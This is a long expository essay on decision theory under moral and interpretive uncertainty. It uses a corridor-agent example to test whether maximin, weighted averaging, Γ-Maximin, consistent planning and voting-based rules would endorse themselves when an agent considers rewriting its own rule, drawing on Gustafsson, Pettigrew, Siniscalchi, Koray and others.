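Philosophers have debated whether people who are unsure which moral theory is true should follow this policy, which they call My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argue that it gives consistent choices over time without comparing amounts of value across theories. They say its main rivals either fall to moral versions of the money pump (a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off) or need some non-arbitrary way to make those comparisons. Averaging needs such a way because it must convert units of value in one theory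 into units in another, and the theories don't specify a conversion rate. In the corridor, nothing in A or B implies that an hour in A's favoured place is worth an hour in B's, even though both scores are fractions of a day.

The standard objection is that the policy ignores how much is at stake. With a weight of 0.55 on A, the agent would take the compromise on menu 2, gaining 0.4 by A's measure and losing 0.6 by B's. If the weight on A dropped to 0.45, it would switch to following B on every menu. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, doesn't find this objection decisive, because "more is at stake for B" already assumes an exchange rate between A and B. He argues against his earlier view for a different reason, which doesn't require an exchange rate.

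In his example, an agent gives two moral theories, T₁ and T₂, a credence of 0.5 each. It knows that coming news will raise one of these credences, say to 0.6. If the news favours T₁, the agent will choose between an option worth 5 by T₁ and 1 by T₂, and a compromise worth 4 by each. If the news favours T₂, it will face the same choice with the theories swapped. An agent that follows its favourite theory rejects the compromise in both cases. If T₁ is true, the news favours T₁ with probability 0.6, so by T₁ this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 by T₂. Always taking the compromise is worth 4 by both.

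It is a little odd for the news to determine which menu the agent faces, so Gustafsson also gives a version in which a separate chance event determines it. In that version, the favourite-theory plan scores 5.3 by each theory, and a plan of always compromising scores 6. He thinks the problem is general. Without exchange rates, an agent facing such a menu knows only that the theories disagree and that one is slightly more credible. It's hard to see what the agent could do except follow the more credible theory, and doing so every time produces the worse plan.

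His numbers also apply to rewriting. Before the news arrives, the best plan by T₁ is to reject the compromise only if the news favours T₁, which is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6. The mirror-image plan has the same value by T₂. So whichever theory the agent treats as its favourite at that point, another plan is better by that theory than the one the agent is going to follow. Although "follow A" is the best rule by A's standard, "follow whichever interpretation is currently most probable" may not be the best rule by the standard of the interpretation it selects.

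The agent learns nothing new in the corridor example, so the problem doesn't arise there. In other cases, an agent could avoid the problem by settling on A permanently, because no rule does better than following A by A's scores. It would then have to ignore any later evidence for B. Gustafsson rejects a similar fix, in which the agent makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, because this fix ignores new evidence and gives one moment special authority over all later ones.

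He ends up closer to the weighted average. Its exchange rates may well be arbitrary, but an agent that keeps them constant never follows a plan that is worse by every theory it takes seriously, and he thinks this might make the weighted average the best approach available. He also leaves open the possibility that it is irrational to give credence to more than one moral theory. He admits that this doesn't help someone who is uncertain, since they still wouldn't know which theory to be certain of.

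## Whether the maximin rule would keep itself

A weighted-average agent keeps its own rule when it compares that rule with the alternatives. A maximin agent may not, depending on whether it compares the rules before or after it learns which menu of options it faces.

### Before and after the menu arrives

Suppose the agent in the corridor rates each rule by the lower of its scores under A and B. The night before, when the two menus are equally likely, it averages each rule's scores across the menus, separately under A and B, and takes the lower average. In the morning it sees the menu and uses only the scores on that menu.

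| Translation rule | Night before | Morning, menu 1 | Morning, menu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Follow B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximin, menu by menu | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The night before, equal weighting scores 0.5 and maximin scores 0.4, so the agent should rewrite its rule. Following A or B alone would be worse than keeping maximin, since each leaves the other interpretation with an average of 0.2. If the agent waits until it sees menu 1, equal weighting scores 0 and maximin scores 0.4. Following B also scores 0.4, because it picks the same compromise as maximin, so the agent has no reason to change its rule. The same is true of menu 2, with A in place of B.

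The agent learns nothing overnight about which interpretation is correct. But once menu 1 arrives, the agent no longer considers the menu that suits B, so the equal-weight rule's worst case is its score of zero under B. Worst cases on different menus offset one another only if the agent judges the menus together. The proof that agents keep their goals fails for maximin for the same reason.

The rewrite lasts only if it also replaces the standard the agent uses to judge its rules. If the agent always judges by whatever rule it is running, then after the rewrite it judges by equal weights. It prefers the all-day option on either menu, so it has no reason to switch back. But if maximin stays in place as a separate judge, the agent will restore its old rule as soon as it sees the menu, and the rewrite will achieve nothing.

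Whether another rule beats maximin also depends on the forecast. If menu 1 has probability p, the equal-weight rule averages p when judged by A and 1 − p when judged by B, and its score is the smaller of the two. That score exceeds 0.4 only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, no other rule in the table beats maximin.

A randomised rule can still beat the menu-by-menu rule. Taking the all-day option instead of the compromise on menu 1 gains 0.6 by A and loses 0.4 by B, and on menu 2 the gain and loss swap. If the agent makes each of these two switches with overall probability t, both averages rise by 0.6t − 0.4t = 0.2t. For example, if menu 1 has probability 0.8, the agent could take the all-day option every time on menu 2 and a quarter of the time on menu 1. Then t = 0.2, and the average is 0.44 by both interpretations. So if randomised rules are available, an agent judging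 by maximin would drop its menu-by-menu rule under any forecast that leaves both menus possible.

The agent has to change its behaviour on both menus at once. If it changed only its response to menu 1, it would be following A, and if it changed only its response to menu 2, it would be following B, and both score 0.2. An agent that considered one change at a time would reject each and stay with maximin, even though making both together would be an improvement by A and by B.

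### Asking a theory of choice about itself

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew and colleagues ask this question about theories of rational choice in general. They define a picking strategy as a function that selects one option from each decision the agent might face. A strategy's value in a given decision and state of the world is the value of the option it selects. An agent that assigns probabilities to the decisions it might face can therefore use its own theory to compare strategies. They call a theory self-undermining if it rules out every strategy that follows the theory.

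Their first case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a lottery with 100 tickets, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble that pays £5 million on 10 tickets, £1 million on 89 and nothing on one. Yet they also prefer £5 million on 10 tickets to £1 million on 11, with nothing on the rest in either case. Expected utility theory rules out holding both preferences, but several theories of risk permit it.

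Suppose someone with these preferences may get to choose between two investments. Safe pays £1 million. Risky pays nothing if a certain company goes bust, which has probability 1/11, and £5 million otherwise. Suppose she would choose Risky. The day before, she thinks there is an 11 per cent chance that she will get this choice, and that otherwise she will simply receive £1 million. Picking Risky if she gets the choice would then give her a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. This is the gamble she turned down in favour of £1 million for certain, so she would rather her stockbroker picked Safe.

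If she would choose Safe instead, the example works with £0 in place of £1 million. Her stockbroker's strategies then match the second pair of lotteries, and she would rather he picked Risky. If she is indifferent, adding a small amount such as £1 to Risky makes her choose it, and if the amount is small enough, she will still prefer the strategy of picking Safe.

The Independence Principle underlies these cases. It requires an agent that prefers one option to another to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. Pettigrew and colleagues show that any violation of the principle produces a self-undermining case. Maximin violates it in the corridor. On menu 1 alone, maximin ranks the compromise (worst score 0.4) above the right end (worst score 0). If each is mixed with an even chance of standing one step away all day, the compromise averages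 0.2 by A and 0.7 by B, while the right end averages 0.5 by both. The worst scores are now 0.2 and 0.5, so maximin ranks the right end higher.

### From unknown probabilities to unknown interpretations

The theory closest to the maximin rule is Γ-Maximin (gamma-maximin), which is for agents who can't narrow their uncertainty down to one probability function and so use a set of them. The agent calculates each option's expected utility under every function in the set, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

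Pettigrew and colleagues test Γ-Maximin with bets on a ball drawn from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix. In the first decision, the agent can take £10 if the ball is red, or a sure £1 plus £10 if it is black. In the second, it can take a sure £1 plus £10 if the ball is red or yellow, or £10 if it is black or yellow. Γ-Maximin picks the red bet and then the black-or-yellow bet, because the number of balls that win those bets is known. If the two decisions are equally likely, this strategy averages £5 whatever the colour of the ball, while the opposite strategy averages £6, so Γ-Maximin itself ranks the opposite strategy higher.

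For the corridor, we can treat "A is correct" and "B is correct" as two states of the world, with the probability w of A anywhere from 0 to 1. A rule's expected score is w times its score by A plus (1 − w) times its score by B. This is a straight line in w, so its minimum is at one end, where it equals the lower of the two scores. Maximin over interpretations is therefore Γ-Maximin with the widest possible set of probabilities, given that A and B share a scale. Someone who doubts that there is any fact about which interpretation is correct can still use this arithmetic, but will find it harder to say what w is a probability of.

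The result covers more than a few chosen examples. Suppose the agent has precise probabilities for the decisions ahead, spread widely enough that two options almost never tie for best, whichever w the agent might use. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that Γ-Maximin then permits only strategies that match expected utility with one fixed w, apart from decisions that have probability zero. The two menus in the corridor don't meet this condition, because an agent with a weight of exactly 0.4 on A is indifferent on menu 1. That is why the agent can keep the menu-by-menu rule there even with a lopsided forecast. Pettigrew and colleagues add that the condition isn't needed if randomised strategies are available, which fits the coin-toss rule above.

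An earlier calculation by Pettigrew suggests which weight the agent would adopt on more ordinary menus. He considered a single future decision with two options and two states, where each of the four scores is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When the set of probabilities runs from 0 to any higher limit, Γ-Maximin ranks itself below expected utility calculated with the set's midpoint. For the full range from 0 to 1, the midpoint is 0.5, which is equal weighting.

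However, an agent that keeps maximin loses less than 0.02 on such a menu, compared with 0.1 in the corridor. The higher of the two options' worst scores averages 7/15, and the same option's other score averages 11/15, so an agent that follows maximin averages 0.6 by each interpretation. The equal-weight agent takes the option with the higher mean score, which averages 37/60, or about 0.617.

An agent with no probabilities for the menus could instead take the worst case over menus as well as interpretations. Menu-by-menu maximin then scores 0.4 in the corridor and every other rule in the table scores 0, so maximin keeps itself. Pettigrew also finds that maximin permits itself when any menu might come up, but this result is less impressive. Some menus offer only zeros, so every rule has the same worst case and all of them are permissible. Maximin still passes if one adds a clause against choosing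 an option when another is at least as good in every state and better in some. Maximin's trouble comes from averaging over menus while taking the worst case over interpretations.

Other agents have the same problem with timing but don't become weighted averagers. *Agents that don't become maximisers* describes one that wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. Chance will remove one of three actions, worth 0, 4 and 11, and the agent must take one of the remaining two. Beforehand, it can plan to take 0 over 4, 4 over 11 and 11 over 0, which averages 5. If it waits and finds only 0 and 4 left, it can't get into the range, so it has a reason to modify itself in advance. But its plan ranks the actions in a circle, which no maximiser would do. Maximin doesn't lead to such a plan because a rule that scores higher by both interpretations always has a higher worst score too, so the agent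 never has a reason to turn down such an improvement.

### Rules that leave several options open

Some theories for agents with a set of probabilities only rule options out. E-admissibility rules out an option if, under every probability function in the set, some other option has higher expected utility, even if it is a different option each time. Maximality is more lenient, and rules out an option only if the same alternative has higher expected utility under every function. It is close to Bewley's test, but without the rule that the agent should keep to the status quo.

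On each menu, some weights favour the all-day option and others favour the compromise, so both theories permit either option. Both theories therefore allow an agent that considers one menu at a time to take the compromise each time.

Both theories rule out the strategy of always taking the compromise, because at every weight it scores 0.4 and the equal-weight rule scores 0.5. They also rule out tossing a coin on each menu, which averages 0.45 under each interpretation.

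Pettigrew and colleagues conclude that E-admissibility requires an agent to coordinate its choices across decisions it might face, even if it will face only one of them. If the menu carries no information about the interpretation, the agent has to choose as if one weighting were correct. It need not believe that any weighting is correct. It can still regard the all-day option and the compromise as incomparable, and adopt a weighting only to keep its choices consistent.

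Maximality requires this less often. If menu 1 has probability 0.2 and randomised rules are unavailable, Maximality permits the compromise strategy because no single rule beats it at every weight. E-admissibility still rules it out, because at each weight some rule does better. Under Maximality, an agent can also avoid the requirement if it has no precise probabilities for how it will pick among the permitted options, but Pettigrew and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone would put such a strategy into practice.

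Neither theory undermines itself the way Γ-Maximin does, since some strategies that follow each theory's advice also pass its test. Pettigrew judged them more harshly in 2023, when he assumed that a tie-breaker would settle the choice among permitted options. Passing the test doesn't help the corridor agent much, though, because it still needs a reason to choose one option. E-admissibility pushes it to settle on one weighting but permits following A, following B or weighting them equally, since each is best at some weights.

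### Choosing a whole policy once

One repair is to apply maximin once, to complete policies, and then follow the best one. In the corridor, that policy takes the all-day option on both menus and scores 0.5. The agent doesn't undermine itself afterwards because it never applies maximin to a single menu. Rewriting the rule to use equal weights is one way to make the agent keep to the policy.

The obvious drawback is that when menu 1 arrives in the morning, the agent has to choose an option worth nothing by B, although one worth 0.4 by both interpretations is available. If the agent cared about the worst result on the day itself, it has given that up for a better average across that day and one that doesn't happen.

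The best policy also depends on the forecast. When the menus are equally likely, an agent with any weight on A from 0.4 to 0.6 would accept all of the policy's choices. When menu 1 has probability 0.8, the best policy is the one with the coin toss, which takes the all-day option a quarter of the time on menu 1 and always on menu 2. Only an agent with a weight of exactly 0.4 on A would accept all of those choices. When menu 1 has probability 0.2, the matching weight is 0.6. So the agent acts as if A were less credible because it expects more occasions that suit A, although the menus have no bearing on which interpretation is correct.

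An agent that plans only once also has to decide when to do it. A plan it makes before hearing a new forecast may differ from one it makes afterwards, so fixing the plan early faces Gustafsson's objection to giving one moment special authority.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that can't describe their whole environment, gets the same behaviour by changing how the agent updates on news. Each hypothesis allows a range of possibilities, and the agent plans for the worst of them, though it can have ordinary probabilities over the hypotheses. The theory is meant to provide dynamic consistency, which means that a plan that is best at the start is still best after each piece of news. When news arrives, the agent scales each possibility by how likely that possibility made the news, without adjusting the total back to 1. It also adds the value it would have obtained under that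 possibility if the news had been different.

The theory deals with uncertainty about the environment, but the same calculation works for interpretations. Suppose the agent plans to take the all-day option on both menus, and menu 1 arrives. Menu 1 had probability 0.5, so a score on it now counts for half. What the agent would have done on menu 2 adds 0 by A and 0.5 by B. Standing at the right end all day then totals 0.5 + 0 by A and 0 + 0.5 by B, with a worst total of 0.5. The compromise totals 0.2 + 0 by A and 0.2 + 0.5 by B, with a worst total of 0.2, so the agent keeps to its plan.

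If the agent had planned to take the compromise on menu 2, that would add 0.2 under each interpretation. On menu 1, the right end would then have a worst total of 0.2 and the compromise 0.4, so the agent would take the compromise there too. Updating in this way keeps the agent on the plan it started with, even when another plan is better. The agent finds the better plan only by comparing complete plans at the start.

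The agent could reasonably ask why a day that B would have enjoyed, under a menu that never arrived, should excuse a day on which B gets nothing. But an earlier version of the agent, when either menu could still arrive, would have enforced the plan if it could, and a self-modifying agent can enforce it.

### Planning around later choices

The agent could instead accept that it will apply maximin again in the morning and plan accordingly. Economists call this approach consistent planning, and Siniscalchi analyses it in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011). The approach goes back to Robert Strotz, who said that such a planner chooses "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow".

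In one of Siniscalchi's examples, an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green in an unknown mix. If a green ball is drawn, the agent receives 1 whatever it does. For the other two colours, it can choose in advance to receive a safe payment of 0.5, or wait until it learns that the ball isn't green and then bet on amber or blue for a prize of 1. Before the draw, the worst-case expected payment is 2/3 for waiting and betting on blue, 1/2 for the safe option, and 1/3 for waiting and betting on amber. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't green, the worst case is 0 for blue, since there may be no blue balls, and 1/3 for amber, so it will bet on amber. A consistent planner foresees this and accepts the safe payment, even though it would rather commit to betting on blue.

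If the corridor agent can't rewrite itself and plans consistently, it expects to take the compromise on either menu and score 0.4. Suppose it could give an order the night before to go wherever the all-day option is, whichever menu comes up. That order is worth 0.5, so the agent would give up as much as 0.1 to avoid choosing after it sees the menu.

Such planners may also turn down free information, which critics regard as a paradox. Siniscalchi replies that turning it down also limits the agent's later options, so refusing can make sense for someone who expects to choose badly by present standards. This explains the refusal, but the agent still loses the benefit of the information. If the agent can rewrite its rule, the rewrite provides the commitment it wants. Under consistent planning, the agent should then replace maximin, provided it can also stop itself from changing back later.

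### Letting the correct interpretation vary by menu

The remaining repair changes the set of probabilities. *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020) reports that the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that, when news arrives in a given order, worst-case preferences are dynamically consistent if the set is rectangular. A rectangular set contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the news with any members' probabilities for what follows each piece of news. If a set isn't rectangular, the agent can enlarge it until it is.

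Ceron and Vergopoulos illustrate this with an urn of 100 balls in four colours, with as many red balls as yellow and as many blue as pink. A bet pays 1 if the drawn ball is blue or yellow. Half the balls must be blue or yellow, so the bet is worth the same as a certain payment of 0.5. Then the agent learns that the ball is red or blue. The share of blue among those could be anything from none to all, so the bet's worst case drops to 0 and the agent prefers the certain payment. The same happens if it learns instead that the ball is yellow or pink. The rectangular set lets the red–blue split differ from the yellow–pink split, so the bet's worst case is 0 from the start and the agent prefers the certain payment throughout.

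The original set in the corridor has one weight w on A, which is the same whichever menu arrives. The rectangular set allows a weight w₁ for menu 1 and a separate weight w₂ for menu 2. The equal-weight rule then scores

0.5 · w₁ + 0.5 · (1 − w₂),

which falls to 0 when w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. In that case B is correct if menu 1 arrives and A is correct if menu 2 arrives, so the rule picks the wrong place every time. Following A or B alone scores 0.2, and menu-by-menu maximin still scores 0.4. Maximin ranks first again, both the night before and in the morning.

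It ranks first because the agent now allows for the correct interpretation to vary with the menu, which the case rules out. If the designers meant A, they meant it before the menu came up, and they still mean it whichever menu arrives. In both situations that can occur, with A correct throughout or B correct throughout, the equal-weight rule has the higher average. The agent gives up 0.1 to protect itself against a combination that can't occur.

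Ceron and Vergopoulos defend the larger set by keeping it separate from the evidence. Their agent's knowledge of the urn doesn't change, and it enlarges the set only to make decisions. They think a comparison based on the evidence alone misses how uncertain the bet will look once the news arrives. In their example, caution loses nothing when judged by the evidence, because the bet and the certain payment are both worth 0.5. In the corridor, caution loses 0.1 under each interpretation, so the same defence would also have to justify that loss.

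They also quote an objection from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who complain that a theory of updating shouldn't apply only where it gives the results its authors want. Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which news arrives, so two agents with the same evidence about the world may need different sets if they expect news in different orders. The repair seems more reasonable if the right reading of the goal varies with circumstances. For example, designers might have wanted the agent near the door on some days and away from it on others. The agent would need a reason to think so beyond the fact that the repair keeps maximin in place.

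### Whether undermining itself counts against a rule

Pettigrew and colleagues repeat Lewis's remark that nobody could completely trust a consumer magazine after it rated a competitor a best buy and itself unacceptable. They also restate Pettigrew's argument that the correct theory of choice could never forbid its own use.

Their other argument is that a self-undermining theory gives conflicting advice for no good reason. People sometimes do have a good reason to bind themselves. Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast because he expects the Sirens to distort his judgement, and someone might take a pill that changes how they choose if a predictor will treat them better for it. The agent in the corridor wants to bind itself even though its judgement is as good in the morning as it was the night before and its rule has no effect on which menu it gets.

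A defender could answer that the agent will face only one menu. If it is menu 1, what B would have gained on menu 2 doesn't make up for B's zero. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge a similar doubt about whether coordinating across possible decisions has any value, though they are discussing E-admissibility. The doubt is much weaker if both menus come up. Over a hundred days in the corridor, with each menu coming up half the time, menu-by-menu maximin scores 40 by each interpretation and the equal-weight rule scores 50.

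Pettigrew (2025), in *Lecture 4*, gives a similar case with two bets on a tennis match. Each bet costs £1. One pays £3 if a player wins, and the other pays £3 if she loses. Someone who judges each bet separately by its worst case declines both, although taking both guarantees a profit of £1. But Pettigrew doesn't think such examples are enough to reject maximin. A decision rule that does badly in one situation may make up for it in others, and weighing the situations against each other requires a decision theory. He therefore uses maximin itself to weigh them, so that its defenders can't object that the standard is biased against it.

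Defenders can still object to the forecast. In the Allais case, the 11 per cent chance was chosen to produce the conflict, and an agent may never be in that position. Pettigrew and colleagues accept that this counts somewhat against their results on attitudes to risk, where they have suggestive cases but no general theorem. Their results on Γ-Maximin are broader. For the corridor agent, the objection holds only if the agent has no precise forecast, or if randomised rules are unavailable and its forecast is lopsided.

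Another reply gives up the usual way of updating so that the agent keeps preferring the plan it preferred at the start. Pettigrew and colleagues call this "a significant bullet to bite". Infra-Bayesianism, which updates this way, can remove the conflict, but in the corridor it does so by keeping the policy that scores 0.5, so it doesn't justify taking the compromise on each menu.

Lastly, the problem would remain even if maximin were meant only for ordinary choices and had no authority over the choice of a rule, because an ordinary choice can have the same structure. Suppose the agent may either take the compromise or spend the whole day at one of the two places, chosen by a fair coin. Before the toss, the coin option averages 0.5 under each interpretation, so maximin picks it. After the toss, the agent would rather have the compromise, whichever way the coin lands. Designers could still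 forbid the agent to use maximin on its own rewrites, but they would then have to give it another standard.

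## Letting the interpretations vote on the rule

Another possible standard treats the interpretations as voters and the translation rules as candidates. Each interpretation's ballot ranks the rules by their average scores under that interpretation. A's ballot ranks following A first, then equal weights, then maximin, and following B last. B's ballot swaps first and last place. The agent still needs a method for turning the two ballots into a decision.

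### Requiring every interpretation to agree

The strictest method is the unanimity rule, with the agent's current translation rule as the status quo. The night before, when both menus are equally likely, a maximin agent may switch to equal weights, because the average scores under A and B would both rise from 0.4 to 0.5. It may not switch to following A, because B's average would drop from 0.4 to 0.2, or to following B, because A's average would drop by the same amount. Once the agent knows that it faces menu 1, no rewrite passes. Following A or using equal weights would score 0 under B, and following B would pick the same compromise as maximin.

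Votes about voting rules also depend on timing in this way. *Choosing How to Choose: Self-Stable Majority Rules and Constitutions* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) models a group that will vote on a change, which needs a set number of votes to pass. Suppose this threshold is more than half the group and members already know which side they are on. If enough members want the change, the opponents are too few to raise the threshold. If too few want it, they also lack the votes to lower the threshold. A vote on the threshold can affect the outcome only if it happens before members know which side they will take.

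An approved rewrite never lowers the average score under any interpretation. The agent can guarantee this without choosing weights for the interpretations or putting their scores on a common scale. Doubling all of B's scores, for example, wouldn't change which rewrites pass. The reason to protect both interpretations is that either might be correct, since a low score under a mistaken one harms nobody. The guarantee covers only averages at the time of the rewrite, so the score on a particular menu can still fall.

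The drawback is that unanimity favours whatever rule the agent already has. Of the four rules, it would replace only maximin. An agent that starts by following A keeps doing so, because every alternative lowers A's score. An agent that starts with B or with equal weights doesn't change either. The result therefore depends heavily on which rule the programmers installed, and unanimity gives the agent no way to tell whether they chose well.

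The order in which the agent considers rewrites can also decide which interpretation gains. For example, one rule always takes the all-day option on menu 1, while on menu 2 it takes that option two times in three and the compromise otherwise. This rule averages about 0.57 under A and 0.4 under B, so it passes against maximin. An agent that adopts it first can't then move to equal weights, because A's average would fall to 0.5. A mirror-image rule would lock in the same advantage for B.

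Every extra interpretation also adds a veto. Suppose the agent keeps a far-fetched interpretation C, which scores the agent by the fraction of the day it spends walking. The compromise has the agent walk between two places for a fifth of the day, while the all-day options involve no walking. Under C, maximin averages 0.2 and equal weights averages 0, so the rewrite to equal weights now fails. The agent therefore needs some test of which interpretations should get a veto.

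### Counting votes

Counting votes removes the vetoes, but it works poorly with only two ballots. Plurality counts only first choices, so following A and following B tie with one vote each. A majority of two voters is both of them, so a head-to-head majority vote is much the same as unanimity. If the agent gives A 51 votes and B 49 because A is slightly more plausible, A's ballot wins every time, and the agent behaves as if it followed its most probable interpretation.

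A Borda count uses the whole ranking. With four candidates, first place earns 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place 0.

| Translation rule | Points from A's ballot | Points from B's ballot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Follow B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal-weight average | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Maximin, menu by menu | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Equal weights wins by one point, but only because maximin is one of the options. If the agent first removes maximin because both ballots rank equal weights above it, the other three rules tie with 2 points each.

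Adding candidates can change the winner. Suppose the agent also considers two versions of following B that waste 10 and 20 per cent of the day. They average 0.18 and 0.16 under A, and 0.63 and 0.56 under B. The original version scores higher than both under either interpretation, so there is no reason to adopt them. But both rank above equal weights on B's ballot and at the bottom of A's, so following B now wins by 7 points to 6.

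Adding a voter can change the result even more. With the original four rules, C's ballot ranks maximin first, following A and following B joint second, and equal weights last. If tied rules share their points, the three ballots give maximin 5 points, following A and following B 4.5 each, and equal weights 4, so adding one absurd ballot reverses the whole order.

Different voting methods thus give different results from the same two ballots, so the agent also needs a way to choose a voting method. It could check whether each method would select itself when used to make that choice.

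### Koray's theorem

In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, Koray (2000) asks this about voting methods in general. For him, a method takes every voter's ranking of the options and picks one option, and it must work for any number of options.

Voters rank the methods by the options those methods would pick. If method F would pick option x and method G would pick option y, a voter who prefers x to y also prefers F to G. If both would pick the same option, the voter is indifferent, and one can break the tie either way. One can then apply F to the voters' rankings of the methods. F is self-selective if it picks itself under at least one way of breaking the ties. It is universally self-selective if it does so for all possible rankings of the options and against any finite set of rivals.

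The test requires a method to pick itself under only one way of breaking ties. Koray and Slinko (2008), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, point out that requiring this for every way would make the test useless. If all the methods pick the same option, the voters are indifferent between them, so any ranking of the methods is a possible tie-break, and no reasonable method would pick itself under every ranking.

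The theorem is about methods that are neutral and unanimous. A neutral method ignores the names of the options, so if two options swap places on every ballot, they also swap places in the result. Neutrality lets a method for choosing among options also choose among methods. A unanimous method picks an option whenever every voter ranks it first. This condition is much weaker than the unanimity rule, because it applies only when all voters share a favourite.

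Koray proves that with three or more options, a neutral and unanimous method is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning it always picks one particular voter's favourite.

Koray and Slinko show how the Borda count can fail to choose itself. Two voters rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Borda picks b, with 9 points to a's 8, while a dictatorship of the first voter picks a. If the same people vote on which of the two methods to use, the first two prefer the dictatorship, because they prefer a to b, and the third prefers Borda. With two candidates, a Borda count is a majority vote, so Borda picks the dictatorship.

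Borda doesn't always reject itself. In another of their examples, 19 voters rank four options, and Borda, plurality, plurality with a runoff and a Condorcet method (one that picks any option that beats every other head to head) each pick a different one. The ballots over methods are then the same as the ballots over options except for the names, so each neutral method picks itself.

Problems arise when the rivals cover only some of the options. If F picks x from the full list, then for any shorter list that contains x, there are rivals that between them pick the other options on it. The voters rank F and these rivals in the same order as the options on the shorter list, so if F picks itself, it must also pick x from that list. A self-selective method therefore can't change its winner when losing options drop out. The Borda count in the corridor fails this condition, because removing maximin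 turned a win for equal weights into a tie.

From here, Koray and Slinko follow the proof of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. F's choices between pairs of options form an order with no cycles. A group of voters is decisive if F sides with it whenever its members agree about two options and everyone else disagrees with them. They take a decisive group that leaves out at least one voter and split it into two parts. The first part ranks three options a, b, c, the second part ranks them b, c, a, and everyone outside the group ranks them c, a, b.

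The whole group prefers b to c, so F ranks b above c. If F also ranks b above a, which only the second part prefers, the second part is decisive. If F ranks a above b, it must also rank a above c, which only the first part prefers, so the first part is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive voter. Further steps show that F must always pick one voter's first choice or always pick one voter's last choice, and a unanimous method can't do the latter.

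In the corridor, a dictatorship amounts to following one interpretation. If A's ballot alone decides, the agent adopts the rule of following A. Each interpretation was already known to rank the rule of following itself first. The theorem adds that dictatorships are the only neutral, unanimous methods based on rankings that always choose themselves, but it gives no reason to prefer A's dictatorship to B's.

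The Borda count can't reliably choose itself here either. Suppose the candidates are Borda, which would select equal weights, "A decides", which would select following A, and "B decides", which would select following B. A's ballot ranks "A decides" first, Borda second and "B decides" last, and B's ballot is the reverse. All three methods tie with 2 points each.

### Restricting the rivals or the rankings

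Koray and Slinko think the universal test is too demanding, because a method has to choose itself even against rivals that no society would consider. They suggest that a constitution could exclude some methods in advance. Their main example allows only efficient methods, which never pick an option when every voter prefers the same alternative. With three or more voters, this restriction lets exactly one more kind of method pass, which picks the efficient option that a particular voter likes least. They argue that this method depends on everyone's ballot and gives nobody an unfair advantage.

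With two voters, this method is a dictatorship of the other voter. Any option that A ranks below B's favourite is inefficient, because both ballots rank B's favourite above it. The efficient option that A ranks last is therefore always B's favourite, which in the corridor is following B.

Koray and Unel (2003), in *Characterization of self-selective social choice functions on the tops-only domain*, restrict the rivals to methods that use only each voter's first choice. Among neutral and unanimous methods of this kind, only dictatorships are self-selective. Ünel (1999) restricted the voters' rankings instead and found that some self-selective methods are not dictatorial if the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the options fit on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. For an odd number of voters, one such method is to pick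 the median of their favourites, which stays the same if losing options drop out.

The three efficient rules in the corridor fit on a line, with equal weights between follow A and follow B. Maximin doesn't fit, because it would have to be further from both ends than equal weights is. Two voters have no middle favourite, but a third interpretation could supply one. Suppose interpretation D scores the fraction of the day that the agent spends at either of the last two places. Under D, equal weights scores 1 and the other two rules score 0.9 each, so equal weights is the middle favourite. D is a much more natural reading of the goal than C, but the agent would still need a reason to give D a vote other than breaking the tie.

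The thesis *Measuring self-selectivity via generalized Condorcet rules* limits the rivals to particular versions of those rules and also finds self-selective methods that are not dictatorial. It proposes a degree of self-selectivity for comparing how strongly methods select themselves. But a method that chooses itself only from a restricted list of rivals gives the agent little guidance unless the agent has an independent reason for the restriction.

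### Families of methods

A weaker test requires each method to choose a member of its own family, not necessarily itself. *Universally Selection-Closed Families of Social Choice Functions* (Şenocak, 2009) calls a family that passes this test selection-closed. In an example with four voters, a Borda method and a Condorcet method each pick the other. The vote between them is tied, and they break the tie in favour of different voters. These choices pass the test if the two methods form a family. But when the Condorcet method is paired with a dictatorship, it picks the dictatorship, which is outside the family.

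Apart from the family of all neutral methods, the only selection-closed families contain just dictatorships and methods that always pick one voter's last choice. Şenocak proves this, and *Selection closedness and scoring correspondences* (2024) gives the same result and a still weaker test, in which other members of a method's family can be added to the ballot to help it win. Many scoring methods pass this test if, as in Borda, each place earns strictly more points than the next. The families of efficient methods and of Condorcet methods fail it.

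Adding candidates to the earlier contest between Borda and the dictatorship can help Borda pick itself. Suppose we add two more versions of Borda that also pick b and differ from the original only in how they break ties elsewhere. Two voters rank the dictatorship first and one ranks it last, so it gets 6 points. If every voter ranks the original Borda ahead of its two near-copies, it gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 points and picks itself. This seems closer to stuffing the ballot than to consistency. The sluggish copies helped following B in much the same way.

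### A separate rule for amendments

Barberà and Jackson require less than Koray does. They call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative rule would get enough votes, under the current rule, to replace it. The current rule doesn't have to win a contest against all its rivals at once.

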